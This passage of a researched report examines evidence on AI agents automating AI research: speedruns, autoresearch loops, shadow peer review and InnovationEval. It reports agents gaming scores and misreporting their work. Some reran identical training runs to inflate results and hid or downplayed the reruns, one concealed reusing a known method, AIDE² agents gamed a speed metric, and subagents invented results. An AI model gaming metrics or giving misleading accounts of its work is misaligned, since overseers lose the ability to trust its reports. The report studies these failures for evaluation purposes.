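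Two of the tasks in Singularity-Bench, pre-training and mid-training, depend on different skills. Zhou and colleagues attribute success in pre-training mainly to how much computation the agents got out of the chips, which is an engineering problem. Success in mid-training depended more on choosing and formatting the data. Across the eleven agents, the rank correlation between the published scores on the two tasks is 0.61. But the three agents built on proprietary models take the top three places in both tasks, in the same order, and among the other eight the correlation is about zero. Eight agents are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the pattern suggests that engineering scores are better for distinguishing much stronger models from weaker ones than for ranking models of similar strength.

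Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average score on 1GC-7RC but did not produce the best single run on any task. GPT-5.5 ranked third on average but produced the best run on four tasks, and Kimi K2.6, which ranked fifth, produced the best run on one. An evaluator who used average scores to predict which agent would find an unusual solution would have picked the wrong agent.

Other evidence on the correlation is weak because the tests of judgement are weak. MLR-Bench's judges gave nearly the same marks to ideas from models of very different ability. TastyBench found that strong and weak models performed about equally poorly, but this counts against the correlation only if citations fairly measure taste.

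Even a strong correlation would predict only which model has better judgement, but a company also needs to know whether that judgement is good enough for research. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents completed all the engineering for two research projects, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both resulting papers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) challenged agents to match the gains from a recent human invention without seeing it, and the best attempt achieved 15% of those gains.

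To estimate judgement from an engineering score, an evaluator would have to measure both in the same models and repeat the comparison as new models appear, because training could change the relationship. A company that trains models on automatically scored tasks directly rewards the skills those tasks measure, so engineering scores could rise quickly while the ability to choose a good question improved much more slowly.

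## How much research can be done by improving a fixed metric

If most AI research consists of raising scores, agents that are good at raising scores but poor at choosing research questions could still do a large part of it.

### Cheap trials in place of judgement

Much progress in AI consists of lowering some loss, cost or error rate. Training GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, originally cost about $43,000. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher and founding member of OpenAI, saying he trained a higher-scoring model for about $73. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

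Researchers can see that a change improves the metric without knowing why it works. Marin's team had to design its three training runs carefully because each used a trillion tokens. An agent that can run a thousand small experiments can tolerate most of its ideas failing, so running many trials may replace some of the judgement needed to choose experiments. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, about a contest with a fixed metric, reports that coding agents made speculative ideas much easier to prototype.

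The best figures for this argument come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) classified each record by how much insight it took. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newly released library or lowering a setting from 30 to 15, sped up training about 21-fold. Speed-ups multiply, so deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, shallow and moderate ideas account for 89% of the progress (ln 21/ln 31).

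The classification is one researcher's judgement, made with an AI system's help, and the records omit every failed attempt. A bigger problem for the argument is that most of the speedup came from existing work. Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the speedrun only 1.6 times. Contributors could progress quickly without deep ideas because other researchers had already had them. As contributors caught up with published research, the share of records based on invented ideas rose from one in the first 20 to a third of the later ones.

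The contest also shows that working to improve a fixed metric can lead to a real invention. One early record introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### Autoresearch

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, was the forerunner of today's agents that improve a fixed metric. People supply a program that scores solutions, a language model proposes changes to the code, and an evolutionary search builds on the candidates that score well. It found better solutions to mathematical and computing problems, including faster programs for graphics chips.

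Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) reduced the method to one agent, one GPU and three important files. The agent edits the training file, which contains the model's architecture, optimizer and settings, but may not change the file that prepares the data and computes the score. The person edits only the third file, a page of plain-language instructions.

The agent then repeats a short loop:

1. Propose a change to the training file.
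2. Train the model for exactly five minutes.
3. Measure the loss on text set aside for validation.
4. Keep the change if the loss fell, and otherwise discard it.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night. The scorer measures the loss in bits per byte of text instead of per token, so the agent can't appear to improve the model just by changing how it divides text into tokens.

The five-minute limit makes experiments comparable, but it favours changes that lower the loss quickly. A change that slows early learning but produces a better model after a week of training would fail the test. Any improvement that doesn't show up in the loss would also fail.

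*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. A person with that success rate would make slow progress, but each of the agent's failed experiments took only minutes. Together, the 20 changes sped up the training of a larger (though still small) model by 11%, so at least some of the gains carried over to a modestly larger scale.

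Karpathy chose the metric, wrote the instructions and decided to try the changes on the larger model. In a later round, described on the forum Hacker News, he also told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 1.8 to 1.65 hours, partly because the agent adopted architecture changes from human contributors.

Karpathy expects every leading AI company to work this way, with many agents tuning small models, the best ideas then applied to larger ones, and people playing only a minor part. Critics replied that companies had long used AutoML, software that automatically searches for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that an agent can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. These abilities do change what the search can find, but both methods need someone to supply a metric that takes little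 compute to evaluate.

Simple rules can also handle some decisions that seem to need research judgement, such as when to leave a line of work. Autoresearch was the greedy search that nearly tied for first place on FML-bench. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with the same loop and explores several directions at once when its scores stall. It outperformed all six strategies in the original comparison.

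### The speedrun with and without human ideas

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a much larger test. It used a version of the contest that fixes the model and data and counts the training steps needed to reach a target loss. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. Over two weeks, agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran about 10,000 experiments. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

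The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they relied on human ideas. They could read other contestants' entries, and Opus 4.7's record used Contra-Muon, a method from one of them. The agent found it only after the team restarted a run that had stopped. When the instructions required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing, but also when an agent broke the rules or spent too long on one method. In one important early intervention, the team had to explain that the goal was to keep improving after beating the first target.

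In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 training steps to reach a target loss, and the human record was 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a run's random choices) and beat the target loss on average by a set margin. A recipe with no real advantage would pass about once in a thousand tries.

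| Model | Steps in best run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

These figures favour models that got more time. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so Fable 5's best run lasted almost nine days, while GPT-5.5's lasted about one day. Two runs of the same model also differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led under equal budgets, and their lead over most models is too large to be noise.

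GPT-5.5 had done far better in May, when it could read human entries. The two tests differ in length and in their rules for accepting a record, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much those entries helped. But it fits the contest's history, in which most of the speed-up came from importing ideas.

Almost every model found similar ideas for improving the fixed metric, and Prime Intellect attributes the large differences in results mainly to how the models ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models rejected an idea after one bad run, or treated their own bug as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but better together. A loop that keeps only changes that improve the metric would have discarded both changes in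 each pair.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect is unsure whether this is a limit of the models or of the contest, and it is not strongly convinced that the winning methods would work in full-scale training.

### What the improvements cost

Cheap trials are an advantage only if the agent costs less in total than a researcher. METR (2026) compared the two by estimating an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

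METR used the original speedrun, which measures time instead of steps. Two frequent contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and started six agents from a record set in March 2026, with more than $10,000 of spending. The agents' expenditure horizons were between zero and about $3,000. At $2,500 per 1%, an agent with a $3,000 horizon has improved training by about 1.2% when people become the cheaper option.

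Some of the apparent progress was noise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve the record, but the gains disappeared when METR reran the models' final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR judged that only about 70% of the best models' changes met the contest's standards for inclusion.

METR's estimate of human costs is very rough, and its set-up probably wasted money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A more efficient set-up would achieve the same improvements for less money, but METR doubts that the improvements would be much larger. The agents' progress levelled off early, which is evidence against the idea that more trials can always replace better ones.

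This limit may already have moved. Fable 5 closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's August test. A year earlier, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) found that the best models struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints.

### A safety problem turned into a score

Researchers can also turn a problem that sounds open-ended into one with a fixed metric. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

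The metric is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model's full ability − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scored 60% on some test and the strong model could reach 80%, a trained model that scored 70% would have a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model only matched its teacher.

According to Anthropic, two of its researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The result shows that a company can buy a great deal of this work for less than many researchers earn in two months. It doesn't show that an agent is better than a researcher per hour of work, because the agents had far more working hours.

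People chose the problem, the metric and the models, and gave each agent a deliberately vague starting direction. The agents devised and tested their own methods, shared findings on a forum and sent results to a server for scoring. They had more choices than agents have in autoresearch, but they could always learn from the server's scores whether a method had worked.

The models were small, with about 0.5 billion parameters for the teacher and 4 billion for the student. The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic therefore could not simply use the method, despite its almost perfect score on the chosen metric.

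Methods transferred better in a later experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate audit with longer conversations. Using several metrics and a separate audit makes it harder for a method to succeed by exploiting the flaws of one test.

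### Agents that improve models and other agents

Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, also offers many ready-made metrics. In PostTrainBench (2026), an agent has a fixed time to post-train a small language model, which is then scored on question-answering tests. Because the benchmark's makers choose the tests, a good result shows that the agent can prepare a model for a known target, but not whether the model also became more useful in other ways. Kirgis and colleagues note that whenever GPT-5.5 stopped early, someone had to tell it to continue.

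AIDE² tries to raise a metric by changing the research agent itself. Srikanth and colleagues used it to rewrite a scaffold for eight days. In its inner loop, a research agent improves code for a set of tasks, each with a fixed dollar budget. The agent sees one score while it works, and the system grades its final solutions on hidden data. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite. The system keeps the rewrite only if the average hidden grade rises.

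Several of the accepted rewrites changed how the agent decides what to try. The original agent always refined its best solution. The final version regularly switches between five general approaches, such as cautious edits or aggressive rewrites, as it works on the best solution so far. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. A search guided by scores found these ways to avoid getting stuck, a common weakness of research agents.

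The improvements also carried over to weather forecasting, one of the four outside benchmarks. Some of the largest gains were on this benchmark, even though it was unlike any of the selection tasks. However, a version from the middle of the run did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

The metric could still mislead. Srikanth and colleagues tested for gaming by having agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, then running those programs in real training loops to see how much of the speed-up remained. By this test, even the final agent gamed the metric in about a third of cases.

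People chose the tasks, budgets and models, and built the agent that proposed the rewrites. The team also tested whether an improved agent would be better at improving agents, which would be needed for progress to accelerate. Over three runs each, the improved agent's rewrites had an average grade of 0.780, and the human-built agent's had 0.782. That is too few runs to show acceleration or rule it out.

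### The unknown share

How much these results matter depends on how much of the work at leading AI companies consists of improving a fixed metric. By the same arithmetic as for saved working hours, fully automating that part would double the pace of research if it were half of the work, and make research ten times as fast if it were 90%.

Nobody has measured how much AI research can be done by improving a fixed metric. Kirgis and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, tested agents that failed at two open-ended projects. The team says it does not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research, and that the skills its agents lacked might not be needed for faster progress. The speedrun can't answer the question either, because it was designed to consist entirely of improving a metric.

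A metric must also be cheap enough to compute many times. METR expects this of some work at leading companies, such as making trained models run more efficiently. But researchers may not learn whether a new pre-training method works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. Small experiments can substitute only if their results hold at larger scale. METR cites research by Gundlach and others finding that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. A five-minute training run could easily miss such innovations.

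To estimate the share of its research done by improving a fixed metric, a company could record for each project whether the goal and metric existed before the work began. It would have to count results as well as hours. For example, inventing Muon may have taken a small fraction of the hours that people and agents have since spent tuning it, even though the tuning depended on the invention.

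## What happens when agents are given open-ended research

In *open-ended research*, the worker must also choose the question and the method, and decide what counts as an answer. A program cannot score such work against a fixed target, so someone has to judge it. In the second half of 2026, three groups published tests that come closer to this kind of work. A Princeton-led team asked researchers to grade an agent's attempt at their own unpublished question. Epoch AI compared training methods devised by agents with one invented by people. METR's staff graded evaluations designed by models.

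### Peer review of AI-written papers

Researchers already judge open-ended work by peer review, and two companies have put AI-written papers through it. In 2025, Sakana AI's system AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers that entered double-blind review (authors and reviewers do not know each other's names) at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's makers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People helped prepare that manuscript, review it internally and reply to ACL's reviewers.

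Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence. Generating a paper costs little, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. This objection applies less to AI Scientist-v2, because the number of submissions is known, but workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance than the main conference.

The reviewers are also poorly equipped to catch mistakes. Submissions have grown so fast that many papers go to people who are inexperienced or work on something else. NeurIPS, another leading conference, asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. In the NeurIPS two-committee experiments mentioned earlier, about half of the variation in scores was subjective. A reviewer with only a few hours may not find out whether a result is correct or new.

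### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the exact question, so they used a method they call a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings or remember them from training. The authors have spent months on the same problem, so they can tell whether the agent made progress. The setup also resembles many forecasts of automated research, in which researchers hand over whole projects and judge the results.

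The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from researchers including a group at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how personas, the characters a language model can take on, are structured and how to control them. The other was about tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect distribution shift, a change between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The authors wrote the questions for the agent without hinting at promising approaches.

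Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had its own computer, access to the open web, credits for renting GPUs and $3,000 of model use. It could start other agents, called subagents, to handle side tasks. One subagent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it on a NeurIPS form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

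The agents originally had five days. By the deadline, they had submitted papers that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time, so the team gave them a sixth day. The team also repaired a fault in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research itself.

The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Shift detection |
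|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments on rented chips, fetched reviews by email and compiled complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found the cause and fixed it. In the shift-detection project, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. These projects would have scored highly on an evaluation that measured only engineering.

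The reviewers also praised the literature searches and thought the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled the authors' own, were reasonable. Training a model on harmful answers in a narrow area can make it misbehave much more widely, but the personas agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect. The reviewers found this minor result interesting.

Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators had predicted what would happen. Some skipped individual questions.

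| Possible outcome | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A grade of weak accept or better | Median probability 30% | Neither paper got one |
| Some findings of interest to the authors | Median probability 60% | Both papers had some |
| A loop of errors the agent cannot resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | The agents resolved all but one fault |
| Shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Both agents took them |
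| False reports about an experiment | 4 of 11 expected them | None in the final papers |
| Cherry-picked results | 7 of 11 expected them | The team found no evidence in the logs |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 expected them | Both papers broke the page limit |

The forecasters were too pessimistic about engineering, and most wrongly expected cherry-picking. But one grader, David Africa, suspected that the results in the personas paper came from choices made after the fact. Judging by their logs, the agents were more likely hasty than dishonest.

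### How the two projects failed

The personas agent set aside 42 hours for open-ended exploration and planned to compare three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after 5 hours without pursuing the other two. Agents in pilot runs had also committed too early, so the team had required agents to explore for 48 hours before writing unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, but this did not solve the problem.

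An early test then did not support the paper's planned main claim, that a trained trait would carry over to behaviour outside the training. The agent dropped the claim and used its computing time to show that the negative result held in other models. Its internal reviewer scored the draft 3 out of 10 and required stronger experiments. The agent ran them, and a comparison with a rival method given the same training budget overturned the paper's new main claim. The agent used the extra day to try one more method, which failed after nine hours on three chips.

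In the other project, the agent considered six approaches to detecting shift and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never resumed looking for a detector that worked. Instead, it argued that the model's internal workings contain no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few signals is weak evidence that all the others would fail.

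Both agents rejected hypotheses based on small experiments with hand-picked or artificial data. Such experiments often miss real effects. Suppose a detector is right 70% of the time on cases where guessing would be right half the time. In a test with ten cases, it needs at least nine correct answers to show that it beats guessing at the usual 5% significance level. It will get that many only 15% of the time, so a researcher who relies on one such test will usually abandon a detector that works.

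The agents made this worse by starting with their most ambitious ideas and working down, so each hasty rejection left them with a weaker project. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The internal reviewer never accepted a draft in either project, and it caught many of the faults that the human graders later found. It described the traits in the personas paper as "hand-picked", as Africa did. But it listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. When they needed a better experiment, they added qualifications and narrowed their claims instead. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

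The gap between criticising and improving matters for training. If an AI reviewer can reliably recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts as a training reward, and research ability might then rise quickly. These two projects cannot show whether the reviewer is that good, because it rejected two bad papers and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same.

Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check their budgets at any time and had instructions to use what remained. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

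Over several days the agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the NeurIPS limit of nine, and would have been rejected without review. Each agent had a credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but only one used it. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the original, and cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the original.

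The team found no significant gaming in the logs. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. One agent made an ordinary security mistake by saving an access token (a kind of password) in its project files.

### A second model, and how far the result goes

A poor scaffold could explain some of this. OpenClaw had a fault that crashed sessions with Anthropic's models. The team's fix restarted the agent with a short summary, 14 times in one project and five in the other, and the agent lost part of its working memory each time. But the project with fewer restarts ended up no better.

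To test the explanation further, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the shift-detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its native scaffold, Codex. They used a setting that coordinates several agents, and a loop that restarted the work whenever the agent stopped with budget left. This time the agent made the opposite mistake and spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate solution, and the few hundred dollars left for writing paid for only a couple of drafts. The paper again had underpowered experiments and no novel contribution, but it did use a real dataset with a distribution shift, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

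Some forms of elicitation helped. In pilot runs with its extended reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 produced much worse writing and thinner literature reviews. Having Claude Fable 5 rewrite the scaffold helped little, because it made broad changes based on single cases, a fault similar to the one it was supposed to correct. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively expect more reasoning, but not more time, to improve the results.

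Two rejections are weak statistical evidence. If the forecasters' 30% estimate had been right for each paper, both would still have been rejected about half the time (0.7² = 49%). The grades and logs are more informative, because the papers fell far below the standard for acceptance and similar mistakes recurred with a different model and scaffold.

The study also lacks a human baseline. No outside researcher tried to answer the same questions in six days, and the original authors took much longer and used far more computing power for their training runs. NeurIPS rejects most submissions, and a competent researcher new to the topic might well have failed to produce an acceptable paper in a week. But the missing baseline does not explain why the agents stopped with money and time left, or why they rejected ideas on such thin evidence. The reviewers' main complaints were about the choice of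 data and experiments, which a larger budget would not necessarily have changed.

The graders were coauthors of the study who knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. It has published the reviews and survey responses, along with logs for the project whose original paper is now public, so that others can challenge its interpretation. The team's instructions may also have encouraged the agent to write a negative-results paper, one of the failures, because it had to deliver a paper and could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

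The coauthors disagree about why the agents got stuck. Some see a lack of creativity, and others see an inability to let go of an early conclusion. Which explanation is right affects how much a better scaffold could help. If the agents were held back by their earlier conclusions, restarting them with an empty memory might help, and they could have used their subagents to do this. If they had no better ideas, a restart would produce the same project again.

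### InnovationEval: matching a human invention

Epoch AI's InnovationEval asks an agent to devise a new post-training method for a language model. Instead of using graders, Epoch compares the resulting improvement with that of a published human method and measures what fraction the agent achieves. The question and the metric are fixed, as in a scored task, but the agent has to find the idea, implement it, analyse the results and decide when to give up.

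In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model attempts a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message. It then learns to produce, without the feedback, the answer it would have given after receiving it. Reinforcement learning usually provides only a score for each attempt, so SDPO gets more information from a failed one.

Owen and Bye report that Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, enough to run eight GPUs for about 16 days. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper in training, and neither could use the internet. Both started from a strong existing method and had to beat it.

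Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's gave a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods that it knew about. On a generous assessment, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it also made training much slower, so comparing only final scores favors it. Epoch arrived at 15% when it compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the task's scope.

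Both agents also inflated their results. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance differences in the scores. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above their average. In the example above, this would look like 15% of SDPO's gain even though nothing had improved. The agents' transcripts show that they knew the repeats would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its repeats out.

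The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, even though the mechanisms had little effect, and barely mentioned the earlier work they drew on. Most of the individual statements were true, but a researcher who received such a report would still have had to read the code and logs to learn that it contained no useful invention. The time this takes makes an automated researcher less valuable.

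Epoch then tested agents that did not need to invent anything. Newer models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and these models showed signs of having memorized its details. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain after adjustment |
| Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
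| Fable 5 | Had the paper's text | Did not match SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | Highest score, but did not match SDPO |

GPT-6 Astra built its method on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention this in its account, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Epoch therefore attributes most of the model's score to memory.

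Fable 5.1's attempt reveals more about research judgement. The agent started to implement SDPO, got several negative results and moved on to something else. SDPO had already worked for its inventors, whereas nobody knows whether the hypotheses discarded in the Princeton study would have worked. The agent therefore either implemented SDPO wrongly or gave up too soon. Weaker models in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments behaved similarly when they took their own bugs as proof that an idea was bad.

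In these further runs, agents that knew the method still did not match SDPO, so at least part of the shortfall behind the 15% came from carrying out the idea. If they had matched it, the low score would have pointed to a failure to come up with the method. The fairest comparison is between Fable 5's runs with and without the paper, since the model is the same.

Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their main test because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits were active in Epoch's runs, the results understate what the underlying model can do. The limits evidently did not prevent all such work, because Fable 5 had the best result in Prime Intellect's August experiment.

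InnovationEval also sets a high standard. Epoch chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and many human attempts at a new training method lead nowhere. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either. The test compares an agent's one or two attempts with a heavily selected idea, and so far it covers only one invention. The 15% therefore cannot mean that agents have 15% of a researcher's ability. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they also say that recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

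### METR's judgement tasks

METR tested models on smaller tasks that depend on judgement. Its November 2026 update, which put the longest time horizon at about a working week, included tasks without an automatic scorer. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems and METR's researchers grade the design. In another, a model scores philosophical arguments and METR compares the model's performance with people's.

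An agent designing an evaluation has to decide what counts as an answer, which scored tasks almost always specify in advance. For example, to test whether models abandon good ideas too early, the agent would need ideas whose value is already known and a way to keep the tested models from recognising them. It would also have to decide how many failed experiments justify giving up. Even a design that is clear and easy to run can measure something other than what the agent intended.

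Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements seem to conflict, but they may refer to different standards. An evaluation can meet a minimum standard and still be of no use to METR, for example because METR already has a better one. The article doesn't define the bar or what the staff meant by useful, so this explanation is a guess. Either way, the best models had improved over the year but were still near the threshold at most.

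Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This task is less closely related to AI research, but it requires some of the same skill, since researchers often have to decide whether evidence supports a conclusion without an answer key. However, philosophers disagree about the quality of arguments more than engineers disagree about whether a program runs, so the difference between a model's scores and human judgements could partly reflect different standards for a good argument.

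The title of METR's update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. Every design needs an expert's time, so there will be few grades to average, and the experts' standards may change as they see better work. Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move to such tasks and was not surprised by the results. He co-leads the Princeton study, so his comment is not independent support for it.

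### Which stage of research failed

All three tests give the agent some of what a researcher would normally have to find, and none requires the agent to decide which problem in AI is worth months of work. They provide evidence about the stages of research after that decision.

| Stage | Princeton study | InnovationEval | METR's judgement tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Supplied | Supplied | Model designs an evaluation |
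| First ideas | Reasonable | Copied or ineffective | Borderline at best |
| Engineering | Succeeded | Did not reproduce SDPO's gain | Not the focus |
| Testing ideas | Too small, too quick | One agent dropped a method known to work | Not the focus |
| Judging work | Found faults but did not repair them | Recognised noise and exploited it | Worse than people at scoring arguments |
| Reporting | Honest but hard to read | Misleading | Not the focus |

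A minority of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought that recognising good ideas is harder than having them. The Princeton study fits this view, since its agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' but abandoned them after poor tests. InnovationEval's results are less clear, because the agents without the paper found no good idea and the agents that knew one could not make full use of it.

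GPT-5.6 Sol behaved quite differently in the two studies. In the Princeton repeat, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In InnovationEval, it reran the same experiment until it got a better result by chance, and did not mention the reruns. One plausible reason is that an agent writing a paper can honestly report a failure, while an agent asked for a higher score has nothing to submit if it fails. The scaffolds and prompts also differed, so this is a hypothesis, which could be tested by giving the same agent the same question in both forms.

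Agents did very well on Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem, which had a fixed metric, but InnovationEval was not easy even though it had one too. Part of the difference may be that InnovationEval's baseline was already strong. Post-training runs are also expensive and their results vary by chance, so an agent cannot replace judgement with thousands of quick trials as it can in autoresearch. It has to decide what a disappointing run means, which is the decision the agents in the Princeton study handled worst.

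Newer models are already overtaking the ones in these tests. The Princeton study used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its team plans to test Opus 5 and Fable 5. InnovationEval's uncontaminated runs used Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 have been released since the Princeton study. METR's results for Opus 5.5 are the most recent evidence here on judgement. When a metric is available, one model generation can make a large difference to results, as it did between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the speedrun.

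It is harder to measure whether agents are improving as quickly at open-ended work, because the questions become less useful once models can learn about the research behind them. The personas paper is now public, and newer models have learned about SDPO. Each repeat of these tests needs research that no model has seen, and a shadow evaluation also needs authors willing to spend days grading an agent's version of their work.

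## What work inside AI companies shows

All the results discussed so far come from tasks designed to test agents. Researchers at AI companies also give agents work that they need done, without first preparing it for scoring. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI published two sets of figures on this work, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving.

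### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Five of Owen's eight interviewees thought a similar kind of agent would speed up AI research significantly. Much of the research judgement is still left to people at OpenAI, who set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI hopes to reach its next goal, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028.

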